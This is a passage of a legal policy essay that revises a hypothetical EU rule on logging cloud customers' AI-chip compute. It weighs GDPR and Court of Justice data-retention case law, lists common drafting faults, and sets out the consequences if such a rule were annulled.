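Article 35(10) can exempt every provider from writing its own data protection impact assessment if lawmakers did a good one when adopting the law. The exemption applies only if the law regulates the specific processing, and a member state may still require separate assessments. The draft rule would hardly qualify, since it does not state a purpose. Even with the exemption, Article 35(11) still requires controllers to review their processing when the risks change.

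*RL v Landeshauptstadt Wiesbaden* (2024), a challenge to the EU regulation that put fingerprints on identity cards, raised the question of whether the EU legislature has to carry out such an assessment. Advocate General Medina thought it did not, because the GDPR ranks no higher than any other EU regulation and nothing in it extends the duty to the legislature. A drafter would still be unwise to skip the assessment. The German court that referred the case relied on an EDPS opinion to question the fingerprint rule, pointing out that authorities had found only 38,870 forged cards between 2013 and 2017 and that the number was falling. The Court of Justice nevertheless accepted the fingerprint requirement itself, so a critical opinion does not necessarily defeat a rule. But opponents of a compute rule will ask how many training runs have gone unreported, and the assessment should either answer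 or explain why nobody can know.

Article 42 obliges only the Commission to consult the EDPS. If Parliament or the Council added a logging duty to the Cloud and AI Development Act by amendment, the article would not require a second consultation, and the negotiators would have to request any advice themselves.

### The revised rule

The revised rule, also invented, is written as an EU regulation because it supports the notification duty in the AI Act. Its lower threshold is 10²⁴ operations in 12 months, a tenth of the AI Act's figure. The provider estimates operations from billing records, assuming 40% utilisation. A customer using the chips from the earlier examples reaches that threshold after about 29,000 chip-days.

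| Original | Revised |
|---|---|
| No stated purpose. | The provider and the regulator may use data collected under this rule only to find training runs above 10²⁵ operations whose developer has not notified the regulator, and to identify the company behind a run of that size after a serious accident. Part (d) contains the only exceptions. |
| (a) A provider must verify the identity of every customer that rents AI chips, and of that customer's owners. | (a) When a customer reaches 10²⁴ operations in 12 months, the provider must verify its name, address and registration number, the name of one contact person, and the name of anyone who owns at least 25% of it or controls it in another way. |
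| (b) For every job, the provider must log the account, the IP address, the time, the number of chips and their utilisation. | (b) The provider must keep a running total of each account's operations and store one figure a month. Within three working days of a customer reaching 10²⁴ operations, it must send the regulator the customer's name and monthly totals, which opens a check. During the check, it must record the customer's utilisation, power draw and total network traffic, without logins or IP addresses. |
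| No rule on separate storage. | The provider must store the personal details from part (a) apart from all usage records. It may link them only during a check on a named customer, if there is specific evidence of a split or unreported run, or under part (d). |
| (c) The provider must keep all of these records for five years. | (c) The provider must delete monthly totals after 12 months, and personal details and technical readings when the regulator closes its check. The regulator must close a check within three months and may extend it once, by three months, with written reasons. If it opens a formal case, the provider keeps the relevant records until the case ends. For a run above 10²⁵ operations, the provider keeps the company's name, the dates and the size for five years. |
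| No power to freeze records. | On specific evidence of an unreported run, the regulator may order the provider to preserve a named customer's existing records for 60 days, and may extend the order once, by 30 days. The customer can challenge the order in court. |
| (d) The provider must give regulators and the police access to the records on request. | (d) The regulator and the police may obtain logins, IP addresses or frozen records only if a court approves a reasoned request about a named customer. In urgent cases, the court may decide within 48 hours afterwards. The police may request these data only to investigate serious crimes listed in an annex, but may ask for a customer's name alone when investigating any crime. The authority must inform the people concerned once this can no longer harm the investigation. |

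A final article should name the provider as controller of its own records and the regulator as controller of its copy. The EDPS's *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) recommends naming controllers in the law, so that people know whom to ask about their data.

Parliament and the Council also have to decide what the Commission may change later. The EU treaties let them delegate only non-essential elements of a law. They could let the Commission update the assumed utilisation or raise the threshold as chips improve. Lowering the threshold would bring new groups of people under the rule, so Parliament and the Council should keep that decision.

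### The reason for each change and its cost

Nobody appears to have measured how much misuse of AI chips a broad log would detect, so the losses below are estimates based on calculation and on experience with telephone records.

The stated purpose addresses the purpose limitation principle and Article 6(3) GDPR, but it also prevents the regulator from searching the data for other dangers. If a large customer's network traffic suggested that the customer was using a finished model to attack hospitals, the regulator could not search other customers' records for the same pattern. The police would have to open their own investigation.

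The rule limits identity checks to large customers to meet the necessity test in *Mousse*. The invented provider would check at most about 1,260 of its 100,000 customers. But a gang that ran a hacking model on 50 chips all year would use only 18,250 chip-days, below the threshold of 29,000. A developer could also avoid checks by splitting a run of 290,000 chip-days equally among 11 accounts. The provider's estimate assumes 40% utilisation, so a developer whose software achieved 60% would need only seven accounts. Halving the threshold would force the developer at 40% utilisation to open at least 21 accounts, but up to about 2,500 customers could then face checks.

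Monthly totals address the Court's objection to general and indiscriminate retention, because they do not show when or where anyone worked. But they also hide short bursts of use. A customer that runs 3,200 chips for nine days uses 28,800 chip-days, just under the threshold, and has the same monthly total as a customer using about 960 chips throughout a 30-day month. Monthly totals would also arrive too late without the alert in part (b). With 10,000 chips, a developer could start a run on 1 March and finish it on the 29th, before the provider had calculated the month's total. The running total would reach the lower threshold on the third day.

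Separate storage follows the reasoning of *La Quadrature du Net II* and makes it easier to claim the lighter treatment given to identity data, but it also prevents anyone from searching all accounts for a particular owner. If one person set up several companies to divide a training run, the regulator would first need other evidence of a link, such as several customers starting and ending their use in the same months.

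The deletion dates in part (c) address the storage limitation principle, but they leave weaker evidence when an accident or a deception is discovered years later. For the largest runs, the five-year company record preserves most of what an accident investigator would need.

The freeze order uses a form of retention that the Court allowed in *G.D.*, but only for serious crime. Its main weakness is timing. The Irish court that referred *G.D.* thought a quick freeze was useful only if the police could identify a suspect very early. The murder victim in that case disappeared in August 2012, and the police did not find the remains until September 2013. By then, a company that deleted its records monthly would no longer have had any from the time of the disappearance.

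Court approval meets the requirement set in *Prokuratuur*. It slows the authorities somewhat, although the exception for urgent cases limits the delay. The larger drawback is that officials cannot browse the records for suspects they do not yet know about.

The revised rule has a reasonable chance of surviving, but the regulator's access to logins is a weak point. If the Court applied *Prokuratuur* in full, the regulator could not obtain revealing login records even with a judge's approval, because failing to notify a training run is not a serious crime. Its power to freeze those records would be open to the same objection. A cautious legislator could limit both powers to company records and have the regulator question the company about everything else, but the regulator would then find it harder to disprove a false explanation.

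### Common drafting faults

The draft rule's faults are easy to see because it is so short. In a longer bill, similar faults may be spread over several articles. The EDPS warns against many of them:

- The provider decides the details. Phrases such as "at least the following data" or "any other relevant data" let a company add fields that no legislator has assessed. Advocate General Szpunar criticised Belgium's law for leaving companies this kind of discretion.
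- "AI safety" is the only purpose, or the specific purpose appears only in the recitals. When the Commission put the purpose of a proposal against VAT fraud in the recitals, the EDPS asked it to move the purpose into the articles, so that nobody could use the data to monitor people's shopping habits.
- All the safeguards concern access. A bill may require judges, audit trails and penalties for misuse while still making the provider record everybody. Under *G.D.*, these safeguards cannot justify the recording.
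- Someone can extend the storage period indefinitely. "As long as necessary" and "until no longer required" have the same defect. The EDPS prefers a fixed maximum with reasons for it, and has criticised a five-year limit in a financial data proposal because the Commission did not explain the number.
- The bill gives access to "competent authorities" without identifying them, or lets the Commission add new kinds of recipients later.
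- An article merely repeats the GDPR, for example by saying that providers must collect only necessary data. This adds no protection, because the GDPR already applies. The bill should list the data.

The drafter must be strictest on these points when the interference is serious. As a rule of thumb, the EDPS expects a serious interference if processing meets two or more of the regulators' criteria for high risk. The original draft rule meets at least two, because it systematically monitors customers and combines their identities with their activity.

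### What happens if the rule is unlawful

If an EU regulation on compute breached the Charter, the Court could declare it invalid. The declaration would normally apply from the day the law entered into force, as the Court confirmed in *G.D.* for the Data Retention Directive. Providers would then never have had a valid legal obligation to store the data.

The Court sometimes leaves an invalid law in effect until it is replaced. EDRi's *Mandatory fingerprints on IDs will be up for re-negotiation* (2024) reports that the Court declared the fingerprint regulation invalid because the legislature had adopted it under the wrong treaty article, but kept its effects until a replacement entered into force or, at the latest, until 31 December 2026. The law's content was compatible with fundamental rights, so leaving it in effect did people little harm. A compute rule that failed because it recorded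 too many people would be unlikely to get the same treatment.

If a national law conflicts with EU law, any court that hears a case must refuse to apply the conflicting provisions, even if neither party asks and without waiting for parliament or a constitutional court to act. In *G.D.*, Ireland wanted any finding of conflict to apply only to the future, because it feared the effect on past convictions and current investigations. The Court of Justice refused. Only that Court can temporarily allow such provisions to keep applying, and only in the judgment that first interprets the EU rule in question.

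The Court has let national courts keep an unlawful measure in force in one comparable situation. Belgium had extended the life of nuclear reactors without a required environmental assessment, and stopping them might have threatened the electricity supply. The authorities could still carry out the missing assessment. In *G.D.*, the Court explained that unlawful data retention cannot be repaired in that way, and that keeping a retention law in force would prolong a serious intrusion. A compute regulator should therefore plan for the immediate loss of its records.

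Criminal cases may continue. National rules on unlawfully obtained evidence would apply to the log. Those rules must be no less favourable to the defendant than the rules for comparable breaches of national law, and they must not make EU rights practically impossible to enforce. In 2024, Ireland's Supreme Court upheld G.D.'s conviction despite the unlawful retention. Even if prosecutors usually win, the defence has another argument in each case that relies on the log, and the case may take years longer.

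Providers face the most direct financial risk. Article 83 GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the basic principles or processing data without a lawful basis. Failing to do a required impact assessment carries half that maximum fine and can also lead to damages claims, as Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)* notes.

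A provider that had followed the law would probably avoid a fine for the period before a court set the law aside. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court held that authorities can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. Authorities also have some discretion over whether to impose a fine, a question the Court considered in *TR v Land Hessen* (2024). A provider that kept logging after the law was set aside, or had protected the records badly, would have a much weaker defence.

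Under Article 82, people can claim compensation for material or non-material damage. A breach alone is not enough, but the damage does not have to be serious, according to Agence Europe's report on a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service's collection of information on people's political preferences. An engineer whose login history leaked from an unlawful archive would have a better claim than one whose records nobody had opened. The provider can avoid liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the damage. It could argue that the state had forced it to keep the archive, though this would not excuse poor security. The engineer could also sue the state, which must compensate people for sufficiently serious breaches of EU law.

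The legislator can limit the effect of an annulment by making the parts of the rule independent. The Court can annul one provision and leave the rest in force if removing it does not change the substance of the law. In the revised rule, the provider can calculate monthly totals without knowing who owns a customer. If the Court rejected the ownership check, the regulator could still receive company names and totals, and would mainly lose the ability to link companies owned by the same person.
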